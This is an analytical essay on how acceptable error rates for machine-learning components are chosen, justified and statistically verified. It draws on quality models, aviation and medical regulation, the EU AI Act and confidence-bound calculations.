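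*Towards Quality Assessment of AI Systems* (Oviedo Lama, Guerrero Sosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the method on a real product. The team considered three candidates. They rejected one that assessed people's skills from videos, because it needed too much computing power and its results were subjective, and another from the car industry, because its documents were confidential. They chose the third, which predicts how conditions on a given day will affect the power consumption of different types of customer, such as family houses, garages and street lighting. It uses 14 variables, including temperature, rainfall and whether the day is a holiday.

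This system is a set of 266 fuzzy rules, not a neural network. The conditions of a fuzzy rule, such as "the day is cold", can be partly true. The system is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same prediction. It had to predict the size and the direction of the effect, each with an accuracy above 60%. Each of these two requirements had one test case.

The evaluators and developers chose the test data by picking four random dates in every month for each of seven customer types, including at least one weekend date a month. The first round of tests covered 34.61% of the rules, so the developers added data to reach more of them. By the end, the evaluators had run each test case 338 times and covered 41.35% of the rules, or about 110 of the 266.

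| Part of functional suitability | Result | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Functional completeness | Both requirements implemented (100), but too few rules tested (0) | 50 |
| Functional correctness | Both requirements slightly above 60% accuracy | 100 |
| Functional appropriateness | The one specified usage objective met | 100 |
| Functional adaptability | Both requirements counted as improved | 100 |

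Overall, the system scored 3 out of 5 for functional suitability.

The system earned full marks for correctness, as a 99% accurate system would have, although nearly 40% of its test predictions were wrong. Its completeness score was low because the tests left out some rules, not because the system lacked any function. The untested rules included those for hot or cold days in spring and autumn, because the test data assumed mild weather in those seasons. Accuracy on such days may be much higher or lower than 60%, and a customer might reasonably have listed them as a separate slice.

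The score for adaptability is harder to defend. ISO/IEC 25059 added this quality for systems that can learn from new information. Under the 2024 method, a requirement counts as improved if its success rate is above its threshold, which is almost the same test as for correctness. The predictor therefore scored 100 twice for one result, the second time for "appropriate learning", although its predictions stay the same until somebody edits the rules.

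Oviedo Lama and colleagues concluded that the method's scoring scheme needs stricter thresholds. The current ones let a product reach 3 out of 5 with a score of 0 for one of its properties. They did not object to the 60% requirement. The company that owned the system found the advice about testing interesting but decided not to extend the tests in the short term, because its users were satisfied and it lacked staff and time.

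The study shows that evaluators can apply a threshold to each requirement of a working product. It is weaker evidence about trained components, because the evaluators could measure how much of the product they had tested only because it had a list of rules, which a neural network lacks. Oviedo Lama and colleagues also expect systems without rules to need more test runs.

### Who sets the values

Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2021), in *Construction of a quality model for machine learning systems*, let the people who use their quality model set the thresholds. They developed it for a system at Fujitsu that sorts purchase requests into three categories. For each part of the system, evaluators choose a property, a way to measure it and a rule for judging the result. The simplest kind of rule is an acceptance threshold. In their example, the classifier needs an F-score of at least 90%, with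 a target of 95%, and a separate model that fills in missing data may have an average relative error of at most 5%.

These thresholds apply to stages of processing, not to subsets of the data. They can help developers find the stage that causes a failure, but would not reveal that the classifier does badly on one type of purchase request. Siebert and colleagues want evaluators to adjust the thresholds and weights to their own situation before they begin, so two evaluators could reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake.

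In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) define functional correctness as the capability to meet "system-derived correctness or model performance requirements", which the component's developers agree with the system's stakeholders. Acceptable error thresholds therefore depend on the system that will contain the component. For example, a car with both radar and a camera might tolerate more misses by the camera's detector than a car with only a camera. If the component's tests show that a requirement was unrealistic, the system's designers may have to change their plans.

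This approach seems better for a contract because it gives a reason for each value. Siebert and colleagues' approach is easier for a developer who doesn't yet know which products will use the model. With either approach, people may be unable to name a sensible value. When Albertini and colleagues interviewed four practitioners about their method, one doubted that stakeholders could name one for very abstract problems.

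Lewis and colleagues have built their model into MLTE, a tool and process for testing machine-learning components. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version. Developers and the system's owners first negotiate accuracy goals. The developers then improve the machine-learning model until it exceeds an agreed baseline. The two sides then meet again to revise the plan and add requirements such as robustness and cost. Developers write the acceptable range for each result into code that checks it automatically.

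The second meeting is useful because developers often can't predict what accuracy they will achieve. It also lets both sides lower a threshold to whatever the model has reached. To know whether this happened, a customer needs to see both the original and final thresholds.

### Errors that a pass can hide

One objection is that we can't learn anything about the remaining errors from a pass. Albertini and colleagues' other case was a system that estimates free space on the cargo decks of offshore oil platforms from photographs. An expert calculated a range of acceptable estimates for each photograph. The stakeholders required the system's estimate to fall within the range for at least 70% of the photographs, and it did for 35 of 42, or about 83%.

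The seven failures occurred in photographs with problems such as shadows, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck. The verdict is the same for an estimate just outside the range and one that shows plenty of space on a full deck. Overestimates and underestimates of free space count equally, although an overestimate could lead someone to send cargo that does not fit, while an underestimate wastes space.

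Supporters of thresholds can reply that the customer should have specified more, such as a slice for foggy photographs and a stricter threshold for large overestimates. This is a good reply for any problem that somebody has foreseen. For unforeseen problems, the customer needs the failed cases themselves, or at least a description of them, and seven failures are few enough to look at one by one.

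Albertini and colleagues criticise the method of Oviedo Lama and colleagues for classifying a requirement as accurate or inaccurate at a fixed threshold. They propose an index that divides the margin above the threshold by the statistical uncertainty of the result, and any value above 1 is a pass. The fraud model scored 1.98 and the deck system 1.12, so the deck system passed only narrowly once uncertainty is considered. The index does not measure how bad the errors are, so it would be the same if all seven wrong estimates had been dangerously high.

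### Results close to the threshold

If the power predictor had been right 59% of the time on both requirements, neither would have counted as exact. At 61%, both would have, and a further improvement to 99% would not have changed the share of exact requirements. With 338 runs of each test case, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

All pass marks have this problem. People accept them in driving tests and building inspections because somebody has to make a decision, and the customer must likewise accept or reject the detector. That is a good reason to use thresholds for decisions, but not to use the resulting count as a measure of quality. One respondent to Lewis and colleagues' survey of 22 practitioners made a similar distinction, saying that ordinary software tests end in a pass or a fail, while testing a model often means looking at the distribution of results.

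Siebert and colleagues reduce the problem by setting both a baseline and a target. A classifier with an F-score of 92% is acceptable but has not reached the target, so developers still have a reason to improve it. A tiny difference in score now matters at both the baseline and the target, but less at each than it would at a single threshold.

Counting passes can also distort priorities. Suppose the acceptance threshold is 10%, and a detector misses 11% of cyclists and 100% of people with umbrellas at night. Repairing either function raises correctness by the same amount, but the first repair is probably much easier, so developers who want a better score before a deadline will work on cyclist detection. The customer can discourage this by also capping every function's miss rate at, say, 30%, whatever the total score. Reporting each error rate beside its pass or fail result would help too,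 and takes almost no extra work, since testers must calculate the rates anyway.

### Missing and incorrect functions remain merged

An error threshold does not separate missing functions from incorrect ones. If the threshold is 10%, a detector that misses 11% of people with umbrellas fails, and so does one that misses all of them. Under Kuwajima and Ishikawa's interpretation, every incorrect function also counts as missing if successful training means meeting the threshold.

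For the umbrella-blind detector, which fails one of its three functions, evaluators could then report any of the following results.

| How evaluators classify the failed function | Functional completeness | Functional correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 0.67 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the first row, correctness covers only the two functions that remain. The third row counts a single failure twice.

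A second threshold could restore the distinction between missing and incorrect functions. For example, a function might count as missing if its miss rate is above 90%, and as incorrect if the rate is between 10% and 90%. One lucky detection would then no longer be enough to make a missing function count as present. But the 90% would be a convention and wouldn't show what the model has learned. The detector that gave all 80 people a score of 0.4 would have a missing function at a decision threshold of 0.5 and a correct one at 0.3.

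The quality models offer two other solutions. Oviedo Lama and colleagues keep functional completeness but base it on whether developers have implemented each requirement and how thoroughly they have tested it. Lewis and colleagues started from standards that include completeness, but their final model of 30 qualities omits it. Leaving it out seems the better choice for a trained component. Engineers can still measure completeness for the whole car. For the detector, listing the functions that fail, with the error rate of each, gives the customer more information than sorting them into missing and incorrect.

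## How the acceptable error rate is chosen

A customer can easily write a maximum error rate of 10% into a contract, but may have to explain why it isn't 5% or 20%. People usually justify the number by how well humans do the same task, how much harm the whole system may cause, the consequences of each kind of error, or a goal set before a trial. These justifications can lead to very different numbers for the same function.

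### Matching human performance

Human performance is a natural standard when a machine takes over work that people already do. Lavazza and Morasca suggest that, in practice, a diagnostic system would be good enough if it matched a competent doctor.

Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, turns this idea into a requirement that testers can check. The requirement uses recall, the share of the right answers that a system finds, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. Suppose the task is to pick out photographs that contain stop signs. Several experts classify the same photographs and agree on a reference set. The "humanly achievable" values are the averages of the experts' individual recall and precision against that set, and the system must equal or beat both. Berry guesses that people reach about 99% on both measures for stop signs, but says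 this needs testing.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measure how much an image can deteriorate before people start making more mistakes. They took photographs with and without cars and altered them in eight ways, for example by adding frost, blur or noise. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and had to decide whether there was a car. Hu and colleagues scored each alteration on a scale of visual change from 0, for a change that people cannot see or that improves the image, to 1. People's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original photographs at a score of 0.84 for frost, but at only 0.48 for random changes of colour.

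When images are changed within the range that people tolerate, a model's accuracy must be at least as high as on the originals. Its answers must also stay as consistent as they are under the slightest changes, which can be checked without reference labels. Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. For example, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell from 99.53% on the originals to 99.08% on images with added noise.

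This standard is in one respect stricter than human performance. The range for people extends until their accuracy has clearly dropped, so it includes noise levels at which their accuracy may have dropped. For a model, there must be 95% confidence that accuracy has not dropped at all. Even a model unaffected by noise would pass this test only about 5% of the time.

The standard is also lax because it compares the model only with itself. In Hu and colleagues' example of a handful of images, a model meets the accuracy requirement because it is right a third of the time both before and after a change in brightness. A customer would therefore also need a minimum accuracy on the original images. The viewing time of a fifth of a second matters too, since a driver can look at a doubtful shape for longer and watch it move.

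The human figures do not transfer easily to other images either. On a collection of much smaller, blurrier photographs, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61. Hu and colleagues therefore say that testers can reuse the figures for new images of the same kind, but must repeat the experiment for a different kind.

Human performance, even if measured perfectly, may not be the right standard for a component. Matching it may be too lax where machines can do far better, as they do at chess, and too strict where nobody is available to do the work or where another part of the system, such as radar, catches the errors.

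Systems with equal error rates can also cause different amounts of harm. Berry argues that a stop-sign detector with human-level recall and precision will cause no more accidents than a human, but this follows only if its errors are no more harmful than a human's. A driver who misses a sign at first glance often sees it at the second, while a detector may miss a faded sign in every image. Every other car with the same software will probably miss that sign too, whereas different drivers make different mistakes.

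### Working back from tolerable harm

In risk allocation, engineers decide how often the whole system may cause a certain harm, and then calculate how often each component may fail. This method doesn't rely on a comparison with people.

Suppose a car's emergency braking may fail to notice a pedestrian in at most one of 100,000 encounters. The system examines five images in each encounter and brakes if the detector finds the person in at least one of them. The detector misses the person in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is

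0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which just meets the target. If the misses are fully correlated, the detector either finds the person in all five images or misses the person in all five. The system then fails in one encounter out of ten, which is 10,000 times too often. To meet the target, the detector could miss people in only 0.001% of images.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between, but a little correlation is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose the detector misses all five images in 1% of encounters, perhaps because of glare. In the other 99%, it misses each image independently at a rate of about 9.1%, so the overall miss rate is still 10%.

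| How the misses occur | Misses per image | Chance of missing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% of encounters hopeless, the rest independent | 10% | About 1 in 100 |
| Fully correlated | 10% | 1 in 10 |

In the second row, nearly all the failures come from the hopeless encounters. Improving the detector in ordinary conditions would prevent few of them, so a threshold for glare would be far more useful than a stricter overall threshold.

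The rule of one hit in five also makes unnecessary braking more likely. If the detector raises a false alarm in 1% of images of an empty road, and these errors are independent, the car will brake for no reason in about 4.9% of five-image sequences. Requiring two hits would reduce this rate, but the designers would then have to set a stricter limit on misses.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), from a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, explains when each assumption is reasonable. Its main example is a system that detects other aircraft with a camera. Sometimes a model fails on an image because of an accidental detail, and changing a single pixel might correct the answer. The next image is slightly different, so another error is no more likely than usual. In other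 cases the model fails because the training data contained few similar scenes or because the scene is intrinsically hard. The next image then shows almost the same scene, so errors occur on several images in a row.

This matters for any software that combines successive images, because standard object-tracking methods assume that errors are uncorrelated. Cima and colleagues recommend calculating average errors separately for different parts of the operating conditions, because a good overall average can hide a weak region. This is another reason to set thresholds by slice.

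### How aviation guidance makes the step

Aviation regulators require failures with more severe effects to be less likely. Engineers calculate the probability of failure for hardware, but for conventional software they follow a strict development process instead. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* treats trained components differently because their errors are statistical. Under this guidance, where a safety assessment needs numbers, developers should cautiously estimate the likelihood of each kind of failure from the model's measured performance.

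EASA suggests that developers first list the ways in which the component can fail, choose suitable measures and set provisional thresholds. They then convert the measured error rates into probabilities of failure, with a margin in case the model does worse on new data than in development. Next, they work out how later processing changes these probabilities, as the rule of one hit in five does for braking. They also look for conditions with unusually high error rates and find ways to deal with them, for example by restricting where the system may operate. They write the final safety requirements only after these steps. If the margin is too large to be practical, they may have to constrain the training or redesign the system.

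The thresholds are provisional until developers know how the rest of the system behaves. Deriving them for each system takes more work than copying a number from a similar product, but the customer gets a reason for the number and can dispute each step behind it.

EASA also asks developers who duplicate a function to check that the two versions have uncorrelated errors. Berry describes a medical start-up where this was crucial. It had several programs that were usually right when they reported something, but none found more than half of the cases. Two programs that each find half of the cases will together find 50% if they find the same ones, 75% if their successes are independent, and 100% if each finds exactly what the other misses. Berry reports that the cases found by any two of the programs overlapped only a little, and recommended running them all. The combination would also produce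 every program's false alarms.

The main weakness of risk allocation is that its result can be no better than its assumptions. EASA acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging, and warns that the error estimates are averages. For now, it does not accept trained components in aircraft systems at the two most demanding assurance levels, because it has little experience of its guidance in operation and cannot yet say how developers should meet some of the hardest objectives. Those levels cover the functions whose failure would be most serious, so a reliable calculation would be most valuable there.

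Risk allocation also doesn't explain how to choose the number it starts from, so somebody still has to decide that one failure in 100,000 encounters is tolerable. EASA says AI should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. This is similar to using a human baseline, except that the AI is compared with an older machine instead of a person. It doesn't help when no equivalent system exists.

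### What each kind of error costs

Another approach is to compare the consequences of misses with those of false alarms. Berry uses two programs that both look for stop signs to show how much the result depends on what a component is used for.

The first program collects pictures for training the second. In a set of 1,000 images, 200 contain stop signs. The program returns 400 images, of which 190 contain stop signs, so its recall is 95% but its precision is only 47.5%. People then look through the 400 images and remove the 210 mistakes, which is much quicker than searching all 1,000. Berry concludes that the poor precision does not matter much.

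We can turn this into a threshold by adding some hypothetical costs. Suppose it costs 1 unit to check an image and 5 units to lose a picture of a stop sign. A perfect search by hand would cost 1,000 units. The program finds 190 signs and misses 10, so if it also returns F images without signs, the total cost is

190 + F + (10 × 5) = 240 + F

This is less than 1,000 as long as F is below 760, so the program would be worth using even if it raised false alarms on almost 95% of the 800 images without stop signs.

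The second program runs in a self-driving car, where nobody has time to check its answers. A false alarm makes the car stop for no reason, and the car behind may hit it. Berry requires this program to match people in both recall and precision. At 99% for each, it would find 198 of the 200 signs and raise 2 false alarms, which is 0.25% of the images without signs. Both programs do the same task, but the acceptable false alarm rate is 95% in one product and 0.25% in the other.

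Besides the cost calculation, Berry requires the first program's recall, after people have checked the results, to beat human recall. People who check only the returned images cannot recover the 10 missed signs, so a recall of 95% would fail if human recall is about 99%. The customer has to decide whether a cheaper collection that misses a few more signs is good enough.

Precision also depends on how common stop signs are. In the test, they appear in a fifth of the images. If they appeared in only one image out of 10,000 on the road, a program with 99% recall could keep a precision of 99% only by limiting false alarms to about one in a million images. A customer who copied the 0.25% false-alarm rate from the test would get about 25 false alarms for every real sign.

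Costs also help to set the decision threshold. Suppose a model gives a reliable probability p that a person is in the road. A false alarm costs C_f and a miss costs C_m. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_m. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a real problem is above 1%. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold rises to 20%. This method gives the best threshold for a particular model, but a bad model may be unacceptable even at its best threshold. The customer therefore also has to compare the total harm from the model's errors with the harm of doing without the model.

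The calculation is most convincing when both kinds of error affect the same organisation and can be measured in the same unit, such as staff time. It is much less convincing when one error delays a driver by a few seconds and the other kills a pedestrian. Few people would agree on how many needless stops are as bad as one death, and small changes in the ratio can change the threshold a lot. Berry leaves the final decision in such cases to engineering judgement rather than a formula, for example when a system narrowly misses one threshold but beats all the others.

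### Goals fixed before a medical trial

Medical regulators often judge a diagnostic device by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of ill people the device identifies as ill. Specificity is the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy.

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic damage. Doctors who are not eye specialists can use it to decide which patients to refer. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, who reported the main trial that year, had set goals of a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5% before it began. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and the program reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

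Fixing the goals in advance prevents developers from lowering them to whatever the program achieves, but it does not show that the goals were right. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a program that only just reached both goals would miss 15 of them and refer about 158 healthy people. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen without the program. If none of the patients would have had an eye examination, the program finds 85 people whose disease would have gone undetected. If it replaces a specialist who would have found 95, ten more people go undetected.

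In January 2024, the same agency authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps primary care doctors assess skin lesions that already look suspicious. In its main study, the device detected about 96% of skin cancers but cleared only about 21% of harmless lesions, far below the specificity goal for IDx-DR. The two decisions are compatible if missing a cancer is much worse than sending someone with a harmless lesion to a specialist, but they show that a goal for one medical function cannot simply be copied to another.

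### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no figure. High-risk uses include recruitment, exam grading and some safety components of products, and no single figure would make sense for all of them. Providers must instead declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. They must also take account of the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This amounts to another justification for an error rate, that a system should be about as good as current methods allow.

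A duty to declare accuracy is still useful because buyers can compare products, and a provider who declares 95% cannot easily argue later that 80% was normal. But a single figure can hide poor performance on some cases, as it would for the detector that misses people with umbrellas. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups of people it will be used on. This would cover a system that does worse for women than for men, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that does worse for people with umbrellas.

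The original text of the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products a year later. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. In 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies to write supporting standards, including one on accuracy. Such a standard can specify how providers should measure and report accuracy, but it could hardly set a required level for every use.

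In aviation, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. It published this general proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply it to individual fields of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Error-rate figures make more sense at that level, where a regulator knows which function it is judging and what happens when that function fails.

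### Who may set the number

With all these methods, somebody still has to decide how much error is acceptable, and the errors often harm someone else. For example, a car maker and its supplier agree on a miss rate, and the driver accepts it by buying the car, but the pedestrian in front of the car never agreed to it.

Technical guidance mostly addresses the companies. Berry allows any measures and criteria that make sense to a system's stakeholders. AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2021), a voluntary guideline from a Japanese national research institute, sets quality levels mainly to give the companies that offer a product and those that build it clear shared goals. AIST also expects end users to consult the levels when judging whether a system is safe. But pedestrians are not end users of the car, and the companies choose the level before anyone consults it.

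A new system that makes fewer errors than the old one can still leave some people worse off, although the usual argument is that everyone gains. Suppose drivers overlook 1% of pedestrians. Among 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them in wheelchairs, they overlook 100, including 2 wheelchair users. A new detector that misses 0.5% of people on foot and 10% of those in wheelchairs would miss only 69 people, but 20 of them would be wheelchair users.

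| | Missed by drivers | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 people on foot | 98 | 49 |
| 200 wheelchair users | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 69 |

The total falls by almost a third, but wheelchair users face ten times the risk. A car maker that set only an overall threshold would call this an improvement, and most pedestrians would benefit. Wheelchair users could reasonably object that they were put at greater risk for other people's safety without being asked.

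Asking every pedestrian for consent isn't practical, and giving each one a veto would block systems that save many lives. When errors harm outsiders, a public regulator seems the best available substitute for individual consent. After hearing from the people concerned, it can set a maximum error rate for each important function, including separate limits for groups whose error rates an average would hide. The maker and the customer can then agree on stricter limits. They can also set the limits for errors that affect only themselves, such as those that take up staff time in checking pictures of stop signs.

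Regulators make mistakes too, and they often rely on the industry for their information, so outsiders need to know why an error rate was chosen as well as what it is. *Using Complementary Risk Acceptance Criteria to Structure Assurance Cases* recommends that an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe, state openly which criterion was used to answer "How safe is safe enough?" If a car maker wrote that its detector may miss 10% of wheelchair users because the overall rate is better than a human's, a wheelchair user could challenge that reason. They would have much less to argue with if the car maker gave only the 10% threshold.

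## How much evidence shows that a threshold is met

Suppose a customer and a car maker agree that a detector may miss at most 10% of pedestrians with umbrellas at night. In a test with 80 such pedestrians, it misses six, or 7.5%, which appears to meet the limit. But these 80 are only a sample. The detector's true miss rate is the share it would miss among all such pedestrians it will ever encounter, and a detector with a true miss rate of 12% would still miss six or fewer of 80 about one time in seven.

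### Confidence bounds

Testers can allow for luck by calculating an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate still compatible with the result. If the detector's true error rate were equal to the 95% bound, it would have only a 5% chance of doing as well as it did or better. For six misses in 80 the bound is about 14%, so the test does not show that the detector meets the 10% threshold. The detector would have to miss no more than three of the 80 people to show that it does.

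For k errors in n cases, the exact 95% bound, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses this bound to limit how often a language model answers wrongly.

The 95% describes the method, not a single result. Kalra and Paddock (2016) explain in *Driving to Safety* that once testers have their data, the true rate either lies within the bound or does not. If testers repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their bounds would be at or above the true rate.

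The same reasoning applies to a minimum accuracy, such as the 60% that the predictor of power use had to exceed. If the predictor was right in 62% of the 338 runs of a test case, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 67%, so its true accuracy could easily be below 60%. To show that it was above 60%, the evaluators would have needed an accuracy of about 65% in 338 runs, or 62% in about 1,600 runs.

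### Tests without a single error

The smallest possible test is one in which the model makes no errors. If a model has a true success rate R, its chance of getting n independent cases right is Rⁿ. For confidence C, testers need enough cases to bring this chance down to 1 − C, which gives the formula that Kalra and Paddock use for test drives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence means setting R to 0.99 and C to 0.95, which gives an n of 298.07. Testers therefore need 299 cases without a single error. At 95% confidence, 3 divided by the error rate is a good approximation of n when the rate is small.

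This test often rejects good models. Testers can make it fairer by allowing a few errors in a larger test, as the following table shows for the same 1% threshold.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a model with a true error rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The testers must choose a row before they begin. If they start with 299 cases and move down a row after each error, a bad model gets several chances to pass. Repeatedly submitting new versions creates the same problem. If ten versions all have a true error rate of 1%, and each is tested on 299 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

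Wrong labels are a serious problem for a test that allows no errors. If 3.3% of the reference labels are wrong, as Northcutt and colleagues estimated for widely used test sets, even a perfect model has about one chance in 23,000 of agreeing with all 299 labels. Testers therefore have to recheck the label whenever the model disagrees with it. They should also recheck some labels the model agrees with, since a model can repeat an annotator's mistake.

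The formula also requires the cases to be independent. Suppose the 299 images come from videos of 30 pedestrians, and the detector finds each pedestrian either in all of their images or in none. The test then has only 30 independent cases, and 30 successes give an upper bound of about 9.5% on the failure rate, not 1%.

### Forty functions at once

If a detector has forty slices, each with a 1% threshold, testers need 40 × 299 = 11,960 cases without an error. Even then, some of the passes may be due to luck. If the true error rate is exactly 1% in every slice, none is below 1%, but each has about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one wrongly passes is

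1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake by the number of tests, which leaves 0.05/40 = 0.00125 for each slice. Substituting this for 1 − C in the formula gives 666 error-free cases per slice, or 26,640 in total.

Whether testers need the correction depends on how the customer uses the results. If the customer accepts the detector only when all forty slices pass, 299 cases per slice are enough without the correction, because a detector that misses the threshold on even one slice has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. The correction is necessary if the customer counts the slices that pass, as in the formula for functional correctness, or uses the detector only on those slices.

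Good models can also fail when no errors are allowed in any slice. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% in every slice has about a 74% chance of passing one test of 299 cases, but only about six chances in a million of passing all forty. To have a 90% chance of passing all forty, it could make no more than about one error in 113,000 cases. A customer who wants all forty slices to pass should therefore allow some errors in each and pay for larger tests.

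The number of slices increases the total number of test cases needed more than the correction does. For the 18,720 combinations in Metzen and colleagues' description of minivans, the corrected test needs 1,277 error-free cases per slice, which is less than twice as many as for forty slices, but almost 24 million cases in total.

Treating the whole detector as one function would require only 299 cases, but these would provide little evidence about any particular slice. Spread evenly over forty slices, they would give seven or eight cases each, and seven successes in seven cases are compatible with an error rate of up to about 35%. Narrower functions are more meaningful to the customer but much harder to verify, so it seems sensible to set separate thresholds only where an error would cause serious harm or where testers expect the model to be weak.

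### What a random sample leaves out

A confidence bound accounts only for chance in which test cases were drawn. It assumes that testers drew them at random from the situations in which people will use the product. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about conventional software, whose reliability can differ greatly from one user to another.

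If the test leaves out some kind of case altogether, the result cannot limit the errors there. Suppose testers have shown an error rate below 1%, but 2% of the people in operation belong to a group missing from the test data. In the worst case, the detector misses all of them, and its error rate is

0.98 × 1% + 2% = 2.98%

or almost three times the threshold.

A representative sample can also miss dangerous cases because they are rare. If one person in 10,000 is lying in the road, a random sample of 299 people has about a 3% chance of including such a person. A detector could fail to detect anyone lying in the road and still pass. Testers have to look for these cases deliberately, and a list of known hazards can help. Kuwajima and colleagues cite CV-HAZOP, a hand-compiled catalogue of 1,469 risks for computer vision. Showing an error rate below 1% for each risk would take almost 440,000 error-free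 cases, even without correcting for the number of tests.

Test data also go out of date. After release, electric scooters may become common or a city may replace its street lights, and the operational data then differ from the test data. Kuwajima and colleagues recommend comparing the two throughout the product's life, and either updating the model or at least detecting the change. Comparing images needs no labels, but it does not show whether the error rate has risen. To recheck a 1% threshold every month, testers would need 3,588 newly labelled cases per slice per year, or 143,520 for forty slices.

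A small change to an image can also flip a model's answer, because a neural network can be unstable even within one small function, as Kuwajima and Ishikawa observe. If the test images contain the same noise as the images in operation, the bound already allows for this instability, because flipped answers count as errors in the test. The bound does not cover deliberate changes, because an attacker who searches for imperceptible alterations is not drawing images at random. A detector with a true error rate of 0.1% might fail on almost every image the attacker alters. For such changes, Kuwajima and colleagues suggest measuring how far testers can alter an image before the model's answer becomes wrong.

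### Failures too rare to test for

People demand much stricter thresholds of whole systems than 1% per image. Showing that the emergency braking system meets its limit of one failure in 100,000 encounters would take about 300,000 encounters without a failure. A company could do much of this testing in simulation. For the strictest requirements, no realistic amount of testing is enough.

The best-known example is the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that this demand is not absurd, because even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a similar requirement, a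 failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Developers normally repair faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also tried models that predict reliability from the failures seen so far. They fitted one to an experimental program whose failure probability had fallen with each repair. The model predicted that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because a program's remaining faults show up less and less often as it improves.

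Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a perfect record. If the tester starts with no other knowledge, the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. To have the same chance of surviving a billion hours, it would first need a billion hours of testing without a failure.

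Other evidence gives only limited assurance. If a company has used the same development method on nine products and all nine met their targets, the corresponding calculation gives the tenth a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, of meeting its target. This assumes that the products are alike. Having several programs check each other would help more if they failed independently, but experiments showed that they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

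The main reply has been that the limit depends on the system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that they never proposed a fixed limit. Cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but testers must then ask whether the simulation and its oracle are correct. Littlewood and Strigini still think that no one can show that a system meets the strictest requirements before it has been in use. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses claiming that accidents are very improbable often turn out to be wrong.

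### The record of driverless taxis

In 2013, US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. Injuries are more common, with about 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher.

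Companies have since driven those miles in service. Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse.

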